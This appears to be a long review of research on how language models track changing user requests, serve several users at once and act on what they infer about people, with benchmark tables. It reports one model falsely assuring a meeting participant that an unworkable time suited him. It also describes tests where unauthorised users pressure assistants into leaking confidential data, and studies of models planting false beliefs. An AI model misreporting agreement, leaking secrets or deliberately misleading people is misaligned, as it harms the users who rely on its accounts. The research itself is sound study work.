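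The first row below gives the average for eight models. The other rows combine each model's published scores in the four areas, weighted by the number of tasks.

| | One message | In pieces | In pieces, with clarification | In pieces, change accepted | In pieces, change rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | 91.7% | 55.4% | 51.0% | 49.9% | 47.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.4% | 61.1% | 54.1% | 62.1% | 58.2% |
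| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | 63.0% | 60.9% | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 73.7% | 34.3% | 31.9% | 25.8% | 23.9% |

On average, scores fell 36 points when assistants received the request in pieces, and less than six points more when the user also made an accepted change. The accepted change did not lower Claude Sonnet 5's score. The large drops in tests of changing intent may therefore have less to do with changes of mind than the tests' titles suggest.

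A rejected change did more harm than an accepted one, which is strange because a user who rejects her own idea wants exactly what she wanted before. Chen and colleagues think that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as still in effect. In tasks that a model got right without the proposed change and wrong with it, 60% of the wrong answers contained the rejected content when the user had rejected the change, and 31% contained the old requirement when she had accepted it. These figures come from ten models, including two that are not in the average above.

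The effect also builds up. For four of the models, a series of four rejected proposals lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 8 points for four clarifications. Even when a single message contained the whole exchange, including the proposal and the decision, accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower than when the message stated only the final request.

Some of the 36-point loss may come from conversations that would mislead almost any model. On database queries, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and the much smaller Gemma 4-26B all scored 93% or 94% when the request came in a single message, but 42% or 43% when it came in pieces. Models of such different strength would be unlikely to score so similarly by chance. In programming, GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93%.

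### What if the assistant knows exactly what the user wants?

One remedy is to keep an up-to-date list of the user's requirements. StateForge, which Zhang and colleagues introduce with IntentFlux, updates such a list after each of the user's messages. A language model deletes requirements that the user has withdrawn or replaced, along with any conclusions that depended on them. If the user drops Manhattan, for example, the model should also delete the restaurant that the assistant had found there. The program then places the list just before the user's newest message, so the assistant's input includes both the list and the full conversation.

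This raised Qwen3.5-122B's average score on medium difficulty from 0.367 to 0.467. Two existing tools that summarise the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392. A summary can easily keep both the old requirement and the new one.

The list may not need such elaborate upkeep. In a second run, Zhang and colleagues compared StateForge with plain recaps that used the same amount of computing. The better recap scored 0.441 and StateForge 0.428, a difference well within the margin of error.

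They also gave the model the true final requirements, so it no longer had to work out what the user wanted. It scored 0.549, still far below the 0.778 it achieved from a single message. Two other tests similarly repeated every piece of the request at the end or restated the user's current wishes with each message.

| Test, model and condition | Conversation | Conversation with the correct request restated | Single message |
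|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues: GPT-4o, four kinds of task | 0.591 | 0.766 | 0.930 |
| Tack and colleagues: GPT 5.5, database queries with switches | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Zhang and colleagues: Qwen3.5-122B, medium difficulty | 0.367 | 0.549 | 0.778 |

Restating the request recovered between 44% and 67% of the loss. The rest must come from something else in the conversation, not from missing information about what the user wants, because the restated request supplies that information.

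The model's own earlier replies may be one reason assistants fail to keep up. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations in which the user had revealed a request in pieces. They replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", then had the model generate the last reply again. Across five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. But it rose by 0.223 on tool use and fell by 0.133 on programming, presumably because the model benefits from keeping a half-written program but not a premature tool call.

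After the same edit, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these results would have changed anyway, since models do not always give the same answer twice. But the user's messages were identical in both versions, so a model's earlier words can evidently affect whether it succeeds.

### Is the user being unclear?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the problem to ambiguity between the user and the model. People leave things out, and the same words can mean different things from different users. When a model has to guess, it assumes the user wants what the average user would want. Liu and colleagues consider this a sensible response to training that rewards helpful answers and discourages endless questions.

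The simulated users in Laban and colleagues' test never object when the assistant makes a wrong assumption. They just move on to the next piece of information, and the assistant can easily mistake this for approval.

Their argument divides success into two parts, understanding the request and carrying it out:

P(reply, given the conversation) = Σ P(reply, given the intent) × P(intent, given the conversation)

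GPT-5.2 scored over 90% when it received each request whole and 48.5% when it received the same requests in pieces over a conversation. If it failed only when it misunderstood the user, it must have misunderstood at least 51.5% of those conversations.

To help the assistant understand the user, Liu and colleagues put a second language model, the mediator, between them. It reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, following rules drawn from a few earlier failures. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6% to 73.9%. A popular memory tool that retrieves facts from earlier in the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5%, so forgetting what the user said does not fully explain the models' errors.

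The mediator clearly works, but its success does not show that ambiguity caused the problem. The assistant receives only the rewritten request, so the mediator also removes the old messages and the assistant's own mistakes. One of the mediator's rules was to use only information from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. Li and colleagues' results suggest that leaving out those replies would, on its own, help with some tasks.

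The formula also assumes that once the model has the user's intent right, the rest of the conversation makes no difference. The IntentFlux result contradicts this, since Qwen3.5-122B had the exact requirements and still did much worse than when it worked from a single message.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that larger models and better training cannot solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information the model needs. In this test, however, the pieces add up to the full request, and the mediator could reconstruct much of it from the transcript. Liu and colleagues also cite a constant loss of about 60% across models, but Laban and colleagues' figures show models *keeping* about 60% of their performance.

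Training helps assistants keep up. Tack and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on maths conversations with changing requests, and its score on such conversations rose from 64% to 76% with no loss on single requests. Chen and colleagues trained four models to answer a full conversation as they would answer the equivalent single message, which raised their average score from 40.3% to 51.1%.

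Ambiguity probably explains some failures, especially where strong and weak models get stuck at the same score, but it is less convincing as the main explanation for all of them.

### Mind-reading or bookkeeping?

Users in these tests usually announce their changes. For example, Tack and colleagues' program introduces a revision with words such as "Wait, I need to correct that". An assistant can handle this by replacing the old value with the new one, without considering what the user believes. The user and the assistant have also read the same messages, so there is no information asymmetry between them.

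The mistakes models make when a user changes their mind resemble those they make with plain lists of changing values, which involve no one's intentions. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 answered 92% of questions about updated facts correctly when it could see the whole history, but 77% when it had to rely on its own limited notes. The model understood the updates well enough when it could read them, but had difficulty keeping its notes up to date. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that assistants often violate a user's correction even when they have recalled it.

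Test scores, even perfect ones, are therefore poor evidence of whether models have theory of mind. The failures still matter a great deal in practice, because an assistant that misses a change of plan can book a traveller a room in the wrong city, whichever ability it lacks.

Some parts of the tests do require the assistant to infer what the user is thinking. After a switch, it has to judge which of her earlier wishes she still holds. When she asks whether two bags would be suitable, it has to recognise that she is considering the idea but hasn't decided. One of the mediator's rules was that a user who has not approved a solution is not satisfied with it. That assumption about her state of mind is risky outside the test, since real people often say nothing when they are happy.

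As a control to help separate the two abilities, researchers could present the same changes as edits to a stock list, with no user involved. If models did equally badly, the problem would be keeping track of the changes. If they did much better, interpreting the user would be part of the problem. The StorySim test used a similar comparison for beliefs, asking for the same answer with and without mentioning what anyone thought.

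Keeping up can involve more than giving a correct final answer, because an assistant's earlier steps may already have had lasting effects. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests this by having users interrupt an assistant during a task on a website. This was difficult even for strong models. In a smaller set of live tasks such as deliveries and travel, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-122B's partial-credit score fell from 0.697 to 0.594 when the user's wishes changed during the task. The drop disappeared when the user restated the whole request at the end.

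An assistant would most need to infer what users want when they don't announce a change, as when Ana only hinted at one by asking about the drive to the Alps. In *IEvoAgent*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 214,111 turns from real conversations with chatbots and sorted users' reactions to the replies. Some users said what was wrong and how to fix it. Others only rephrased the question, dropped the subject or left. A user who drops the subject may be dissatisfied, or may have got what she needed. Cai and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label the reactions, so the labels are a language model's interpretation of what users felt.

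## What happens when several users want different things?

Ana's request for a cabin in the mountains replaced her earlier request for a beach hotel. When Ben then asks for the beach hotel, Ana's request for the cabin still stands, and the assistant can carry out only one of the two. Following the latest instruction would favour whoever spoke last.

Ana and Ben are both principals, people the assistant acts for and whose instructions carry authority. An assistant with several principals has to track what each one wants separately, decide whose request takes priority, and judge what it may tell each one about the others.

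### One user role for everyone

Developers have mostly built assistants for one person at a time. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of what happens when such assistants begin to involve other people. They note that standard chat formats have a single "user" role for everything that humans write. One risk they describe is that an assistant mistakes another person's words for its user's.

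Group-chat software often merges everyone's messages into a single message, such as "Ana: book a cabin. Ben: book the beach hotel." Giving each person a separate role would make it explicit who wants what. The style of the name labels seems to matter little. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tried three styles, including a plain colon and formal tags, and found that models protected confidential information about equally well with each.

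Developers also train models as if each conversation had only one user. The examples used to teach a model to follow instructions normally pair one person's request with one good reply. Developers then often train the model further with a reward model, which gives each reply a single score for how much people would like it. If Ana would give a reply nine out of ten and Ben would give it two, a single score can't show that they disagree.

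Merging messages may also make the outcome depend on their order. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together. When both instructions were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering. When the instructions were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did. At most 2.9% of the replies mentioned the conflict.

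The competing instructions in that comparison came from a user and a saved note, not from two people, so the percentages may differ for Ana and Ben. But they suggest that how a programmer packages the messages could determine whether the team goes to the mountains or the beach.

### Weighing two people's wishes

Yang and colleagues describe the assistant's task as choosing, from the actions it is allowed to take, the action *a* with the highest value of

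w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

U₁(a) is how good action a is for the first user, given what she wants and her private circumstances, and w₁ is how much her interests count. Two kinds of rules limit the allowed actions. Under a precedence rule, the assistant may not satisfy one person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more authority. Under an access rule, it may reveal private information only to people permitted to have it.

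Suppose Ana is in charge of the trip, so her instructions take precedence over Ben's. She wants a cabin in the mountains, and Ben wants the beach. Ana has told the assistant in confidence that she is avoiding the beach for medical reasons. The numbers below are invented, and both people's interests count equally.

| Action | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book the beach hotel | 0 | 10 | 10 | No, because Ana's request takes precedence |
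| Book a cabin by a lake and tell Ben about Ana's health | 5 | 7 | 12 | No, because Ana's health is private |
| Book a cabin by a lake without giving Ana's reason | 6 | 5 | 11 | Yes |
| Book a remote cabin without giving Ana's reason | 8 | 2 | 10 | Yes |

The access rule forbids the action with the highest total, so the assistant should book the lake cabin without revealing Ana's reason. If Ana's interests counted double, the remote cabin would win by 18 to 17. The beach hotel could not win under any weighting, because the precedence rule excludes it before the assistant calculates the totals.

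The calculation is easy once somebody has supplied the numbers. In a real chat, the assistant would need theory of mind to infer from Ben's messages how much he minds missing the surf. Somebody also has to decide who outranks whom, which nobody did in the original trip chat. Yang and colleagues set both the numbers and the ranking in advance. They say their tests measure whether models comply with explicit rules, not whether models can balance people's preferences in general.

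### Three tests of a shared assistant

They used their test set, Muses-Bench, to evaluate 26 models in three workplace scenarios. The newest are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3, among others, but the 26 don't include the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

In the first scenario, between two and ten users give the assistant instructions. For example, a chief executive might want to stop work on a new product while an engineer wants to continue and write about it on a personal blog. In one set of questions, the model lists the requests it accepts, and its score falls for accepting the wrong ones or refusing the right ones. In another set, the model carries out the instructions, and a program checks simple requirements such as a word limit.

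GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.2 for carrying out instructions when they were compatible and 86.8 when some conflicted. GLM-5.3 fell from 94.2 to 91.2, and Qwen3.5-397B fell from 92.4 to 82.0.

These results are weak evidence about theory of mind. The model receives all the requests at once and replies once. Each user has a stated level of authority, and the prompt's rule is that the higher level takes priority in any conflict. The model can succeed by comparing two numbers, without inferring what anyone believes or why they want something.

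Some models still brought in their own assumptions. Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to the people with the most junior job titles and explained that authority depended on who owned the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, apparently because it still judged authority partly by seniority. The scores of the other three models in this test hardly changed.

In the second scenario, the assistant has confidential information, such as salary data, and a list of the people who may see it. Unauthorised users also ask for it, sometimes pressuring the assistant or falsely claiming to have permission. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who learn nothing, and the utility score is the share of authorised users who get what they asked for.

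Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. The model seems to have become more likely to leak as the conversation went on, because ten rounds at the first round's leak rate would have lowered the score only to about 97. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but gave authorised users what they needed only 60.4% of the time. An assistant can keep secrets well by refusing nearly everyone, so the two scores need to be read together.

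In the third scenario, the assistant arranges a meeting. In half of the cases, everyone states their availability at the start. In the other half, some of it emerges only if the assistant asks. GLM-5.3 did best, arranging a valid meeting in 80.1% of cases. It succeeded in 85.2% of cases where everyone stated their availability at the start and in 75.0% of the others.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Valid meetings |
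|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.5 | 57.9 | 96.7 | 64.4 | 33.1% |

Llama 3-70B, an older model, scored only 22.9%. In one failure, a participant called Rupert said he could not do Wednesday at 10:30 because he had system maintenance then. The model replied that everyone agreed on Wednesday at 10:30, assured Rupert that the time suited him, and closed the discussion.

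### Telling the right person

The assistant in Muses-Bench has to keep one secret and has a list of who may see it. Colleagues usually have a harder job, because each knows several things that some coworkers need to know and others must not learn.

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 160 scenarios of this kind, each with three to five roles played by copies of the same model. The copies can write to the whole group or send private messages. Each copy represents one person, so the test measures how a model deals with colleagues rather than how it serves several users at once.

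In one scenario, a manager, a human resources officer and a finance officer have to coordinate layoffs. The human resources officer knows that a particular employee is on protected leave but must not reveal it. Two typical mistakes are for this officer to name the employee in the group channel and for the manager to ask finance about layoff policy.

GPT-5.2 judged the transcripts on whether the participants shared what they should, asked the right person for the information they lacked, got it quickly and avoided serious privacy violations. The overall score is the geometric mean of these four, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. The table shows three of the six models, each with an ordinary prompt and with the method that gave it the best overall score. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better for violations.

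| Model and method | Sharing | Asking | Violations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary prompt | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5, with a coach | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, ordinary prompt | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with belief records | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o, with belief records | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

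Before each turn, the coach method makes a separate call to the same model to analyse what the other participants know, want and think. The belief-record method keeps a list of the same kinds of information and updates it as messages arrive. Both methods raised the overall score of all six models, which suggests that reasoning explicitly about the other participants helps.

However, both methods also have the model check for leaks before it responds. YS and colleagues tried a third prompt that included such a check but no analysis of other people's minds. This prompt raised GPT-5's overall score from 0.53 to 0.59 and GPT-4o's from 0.15 to 0.28. These gains are about two-thirds of GPT-5's best improvement and half of GPT-4o's, so careful checking may account for much of the benefit.

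Asking was the weakest skill for almost every model and method, partly because each participant's instructions list the facts to share but give only a general goal from which to work out what to ask and whom. The scores probably exaggerate the weakness, though, because only deliberate questions earn credit. GPT-5 scored 0.98 for speed, so it usually got the information it needed almost at once, often because a colleague volunteered it and there was no need to ask.

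### Remembering who said what

FANToM's conversations are short enough for a model to read in full, but a busy team's chat may contain tens of thousands of messages. An assistant for such a team normally relies on separate software that stores the messages, or notes on them, and retrieves a few when someone asks a question.

*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested such memory systems on simulated workplace chats in four industries, with 30,000 messages for each. Every question comes from a particular group member, and the right answer can depend on who is asking. For example, "token" may mean a piece of text to one engineer and a login credential to another.

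GPT-4o-mini organised the stored information for systems that needed a language model to do this, and GPT-5 answered the questions. The table compares the best result for each kind of question with the result from BM25, an ordinary keyword search over the original messages.

| Kind of question | Best system | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Linking facts from several messages | 42.3% | 40.1% |
| Decisions that later changed | 27.1% | 25.2% |
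| Words that mean different things to different people | 37.7% | 14.2% |
| Questions about "I" or "my" | 46.9% | 40.8% |
| Dates and order of events | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| Questions with no answer in the chat | 82.6% | 78.0% |
| All questions | 46.0% | 43.2% |

These scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that a simpler retrieval program had failed to answer, so the scores do not show how often an assistant would fail at work. Comparing the systems is more informative. Only one of the five specialised memory systems beat keyword search overall.

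One question shows how the others lost information. A compliance officer asks whose agreement he needs on the formatting rules for a report. He had written earlier that he needed it from Finance and Data Engineering, and keyword search found that message. A system called MemGPT retrieved two colleagues' messages on the same subject, and GPT-5 listed seven groups, including the two correct ones. Another system, Mem0, had reduced the relevant discussion to notes that only named the topic. Hindsight, the system with the best overall score, had also rewritten the officer's message, but its note still recorded that the request was his.

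Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SpeakerMem-R1*, tried to solve this by recording both who said something and whom it concerns. If Alice says that Bob has agreed, the system records Alice as the source and Bob as the subject. This matters because Alice may be wrong. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, the system scored 47.9% on GroupMemBench, compared with 44.6% for keyword search. With GPT-5.6 Luna, however, it scored 42.7% and keyword search scored 46.2%. Recording source and subject has therefore not yet produced a reliable improvement on this test.

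### Confusion, bad judgement or a missing question?

When an assistant fails to arrange a meeting, the main reason seems to be that it mixes people up or loses track of their separate constraints. Yang and colleagues reran the Muses-Bench meetings with a single organiser who answered from everybody's calendars, so the constraints were the same but the assistant no longer had to follow several speakers. The success rate rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for all four models tested, and GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4% when all the information was available from the start.

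Some of that improvement may have other causes, since having a single organiser also removes the negotiation and any chance that the simulated participants contradict themselves. Success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played the participants, so the simulation clearly affects the results.

The confidentiality scenario provides separate evidence that models do not judge each person individually. GPT-5.2 gave authorised users what they asked for 99.5% of the time when they were alone with it, but only 60.3% of the time when others were present, even though their permission was the same. It was also more careful with unauthorised users when others were present, leaking to them in none of those conversations, compared with about a third of one-on-one conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less careful when others were present. Its privacy score fell by 20 points over a conversation,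 compared with 7 when it was alone with the same unauthorised user.

In GroupMemBench, the memory systems failed to retrieve the necessary message for 41% to 79% of the answerable questions, while GPT-5 had the message but still answered wrongly for 7% to 24%. When words were ambiguous, however, GPT-5 usually misinterpreted what the speaker meant even when it had the right message.

The evidence that models weigh people's claims badly is more mixed. GPT-5.2 accepted only 46% of the Muses-Bench requests that it should have accepted, which plainly shows bad judgement about which requests were compatible. But the lower scores for carrying out conflicting instructions may have another explanation. Yang and colleagues gave each model only the highest-ranking users' requests, one at a time, so that it had no competing claims to weigh. GPT-4o-mini improved by 6 points and Qwen3-30B by 11, but GPT-5.2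 stayed the same and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse.

When only one user was present, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.5 on requests taken from the conflicts and 87.3 on requests taken from the harmonious cases, so the requests from the conflicts must have been harder for it. Harder requests could also explain GPT-5.6 Sol's fall from 94.2 to 86.8, which has no single-user control.

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests an assistant's judgement when no user outranks another. The assistant plans a trip for a group whose members have private and often conflicting preferences. The fairness score is the least satisfied traveller's result as a percentage of the most satisfied traveller's, and none of the nine models averaged above 55%. Knowing more about the travellers helped little. DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned 64% of their preferences and scored 54% for fairness, while the far smaller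 Qwen3-4B, with reasoning turned on, learned 22% and scored 48%. This suggests that models struggle to balance people's interests as well as to discover them. However, Cheng and colleagues could not calculate the best possible plan for each group, so some of the unfairness may have been unavoidable.

Failing to ask is the clearest cause when information is missing from the conversation. It probably explains much of the ten-point difference between GLM-5.3's two kinds of meeting. In GroupTravelBench, each traveller reveals one to three preferences at the start, then speaks only when the assistant addresses them or a plan violates a strong preference. GPT-5.1 learned 31% of the preferences, less than half of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share. It was the only one of the three largest models to run without extended reasoning, which may have hurt its score. The task is also demanding. Groups have about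 97 preferences on average and conversations are limited to 15 to 25 rounds, so an assistant that asks about one thing at a time will run out of rounds before it knows what most of the group wants.

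## Do models act on what they infer about people?

An assistant can have a lot of information about what people want and still serve them badly, as the unfair group travel plans showed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls it a "knowing-doing gap" when a model's statements about other people don't match its actions.

Tests designed for people rarely check for such a gap, because psychologists normally assume that someone who knows Ben believes the old budget still applies will use this knowledge when she talks to him. Riemer and colleagues, who drew the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind, argue that researchers cannot assume this about a language model.

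### An opponent who always plays rock

In one experiment, language models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. If the opponent always plays rock, a player should try a few moves and then stick to paper.

To measure literal theory of mind, they counted how often the model correctly predicted the opponent's next move. To measure functional theory of mind, they calculated its regret per round:

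regret = (points from perfect play − points scored) ÷ number of rounds

A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Perfect play therefore earns 1 point per round, and a player who chooses at random has a regret of about 1.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
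| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2-70B almost always predicted its opponent's move correctly, but played hardly better than at random. Choosing evenly at random among the three moves is the standard strategy against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it. Against an opponent who only plays rock, it wins only about a third of rounds, while always playing paper would win them all.

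These predictions are weak evidence that the model understood its opponent, however. Its input was a record of the earlier rounds, and a program trained to continue text will readily add another "rock" to a long series of them. When Mixtral had to reason step by step before predicting, its accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the chance level for three moves. If it had understood that the opponent never changed its move, it should still have predicted that move correctly after reasoning.

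DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B had the opposite problem. It played almost perfectly but correctly predicted the opponent's move less than two-thirds of the time, so it would have done far worse by acting on its predictions. Its skill was also narrow, and its regret rose to 0.91 against a "tit-for-tat" opponent, whose moves depended on what the model had just played. All of these models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the study focused on openly available ones.

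### Mary and the mouldy crisps

Riemer and colleagues count predicting what another person will do as literal theory of mind. Other researchers instead distinguish between stating what a person knows and predicting what she will do as a result. A gap on their tests therefore reflects how well the model understands someone else's behaviour, because the tests do not measure the model's own choices.

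*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models and checked by people. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model being tested answers three questions, each with two options.

1. *Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?* No, because she cannot see into a sealed can.
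2. *Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?* She will pay, because as far as she knows the crisps are fine.
3. *Mary paid. Was that reasonable?* Yes, for the same reason.

A reader who has answered the first question has done most of the reasoning needed for the other two. The table shows six of the 21 models, the newest of which was GPT-5, from 2025. Chance is 50% throughout.

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
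|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |

GPT-4o scored 15.3%, far below chance, so it was not guessing. It consistently blamed people for ignoring a danger they could not see. Gu and colleagues tried several wordings of this question on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-405B, and none scored above 30%. Newer models did not always do better, since o1 was much worse than o1-preview at predicting behaviour.

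The first column probably overstates the weaker models' ability. The person is unaware of the problem in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would get full marks. Llama 3.2-1B scored 91.8% on this question, while the larger Llama 3.2-3B scored 62.1%. The smaller model's score looks more like a habit of answering "no" than an understanding of what Mary knows. Kosinski's first forty stories had the same flaw. It matters less for a model such as GPT-5, because the strongest models have told true beliefs from false ones on other tests. Adding stories in which Mary *has* seen the mould would make the gap much easier to interpret.

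A familiar scenario seems to help here too. Three of the larger models were somewhat better at judging behaviour in stories about containers with hidden contents, which resemble the classic mislabelled-bag test.

### From a state of mind to the next remark

Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *DialToM*, looked for the same gap in real conversations: counselling sessions, emotional support chats, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. They tested 14 models on two tasks with four options per question, so chance is 25%.

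In the first task, the model reads an excerpt of about 200 words and identifies what one speaker believes, wants, intends, feels or knows, or how much she trusts the other person. In the second, it receives, instead of a conversation, a profile describing all six states and has to choose the continuation that fits.

The options can be very similar. In one case, the profile describes a client who wants to fit in and finds it hard to avoid drinking in social situations. One option addresses peer pressure in general. In another, the counsellor suggests that the client may drink because they fear their friends will dislike them. Gemini 3 Pro preferred the second because it matched the client's particular worry.

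The table gives each model's average over the three kinds of conversation.

| Model | Identifying a state from the conversation | Choosing the continuation from a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.5% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 68.0% | 6.1% |

Eleven of the 14 models averaged more than 80% on the first task, but 12 averaged below chance on the second. Yadav and colleagues conclude that most models can recognise mental states but cannot use them to predict what people will say.

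Ignoring the profile can't fully explain such low scores, because a model that ignored it and guessed would score 25%. Mistral 24B scored 6%, so something about the wrong options must have led it to choose them. The researchers had designed those options to closely resemble the right one. Even their professional checkers had trouble, with agreement scores of 0.24 to 0.37 for the right option, compared with 0.57 to 0.92 for the wrong ones. On average, only 54.3% of the forecasting questions passed the checks, and in counselling only 34% did.

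Two further experiments suggest that the models made some use of the profiles. When the wrong options came from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's score in counselling rose from 15% to 95%. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to matching topics, which is probably right. The other experiment is harder to explain this way. They replaced each profile with one that contradicted the right answer, and added the option "none of the above". Mistral 24B chose this option at least 97% of the time, but almost never did so in a separate check with the original profiles, where one of the continuations was right. It could evidently tell when a profile ruled out every continuation, but not which of several similar continuations fitted best.

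The evidence that people can do this task comes from 20 counselling questions. A professional counsellor got all of them right. A co-author of the paper with experience of assessing such dialogues got 16, as did Gemini 3 Pro. This is good evidence that an expert can find the answers, so impossible questions don't fully explain GPT-5's failures. But it is weak evidence that people do better than Gemini 3 Pro, because a score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 56% and 94%.

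Ordinary people did not take the forecasting task. On the first task, they scored between 24% and 32%, close to chance, on questions that were easy for most models. They may not have read the excerpts carefully, or the options, which GPT-4o wrote, may describe mental states in a way that suits language models better than people.

Yadav and colleagues also gave three models some of the missing context on a sample of 100 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28% with the profile alone, 43% with a summary of the conversation as well, and 65% with the full conversation. They suspect that the conversation lets a model match topics instead of reasoning about the speaker, but they also say that the options for each question are all on the same topic. The conversation also shows what somebody has just said, which anyone predicting a reply would want to know. Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure therefore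 seems to come from the unusual format, which leaves out the conversation. The same cannot be true of GPT-5 and Mistral 24B, which scored only 22.5% and 15.8% with the full conversation.

Gemini 3 Pro remains the exception, and Yadav and colleagues tested whether its method would work for other models. They gave its written reasoning to Mistral 24B, whose score in counselling rose from 6% to 60%. GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%. The researchers had hidden direct references to the options, but Gemini's reasoning still showed which ones to reject, so Mistral may simply have used it to pick Gemini's answer. GPT-5's reasoning usually led to a wrong answer, so it was unlikely to help.

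### Changing what someone believes

Choosing between written options is still very different from dealing with a person. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) had people and language models try to persuade a target, in conversation, to choose a particular one of three proposals. The target has to choose one but does not know four of the relevant facts. The persuader knows all the facts and cannot lie.

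In their example, the persuader wants proposal A, while the target favours C and dislikes fast development. If the persuader reveals that A will slow development and C will speed it up, the target switches to A. But B would also slow development, and would increase public trust, which the target likes. If the persuader reveals everything, the target will therefore choose B.

The target was a program that always chose rationally from the facts it had. It told the persuader what it knew and wanted only if asked. When the persuader could see this information from the start, o1-preview won 78% of games and people won 22%. When the persuader had to ask for it, people won 29%, significantly more than o1-preview, which did not reliably beat the researchers' 10% baseline for revealing facts at random.

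o1-preview could plan what to reveal as long as it knew what the target was thinking, but it usually failed to find out. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, and no language model did so in more than 23%. This is a failure of functional theory of mind, but it came from asking too little to have much to infer from, rather than from ignoring what the model had inferred. The assistants that planned meetings and group trips had the same weakness.

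The human results are also odd, because seeing the target's thoughts did not help people, and some never won a game. The game may have been too complicated to be a good measure of how people normally deal with each other.

A persuader can also influence beliefs without saying anything. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of beliefs to bring about by moving people and objects between rooms. In the chocolate story, a model trying to make Maxi wrongly believe that the chocolate is in the cupboard would have to let him see it there, send him out, and then move it to the drawer.

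The test has 120 goals. Some involve second-order beliefs, and some combine up to three goals. Each appears in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600 tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of them and was the only one of six models to outperform people. The others included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025.

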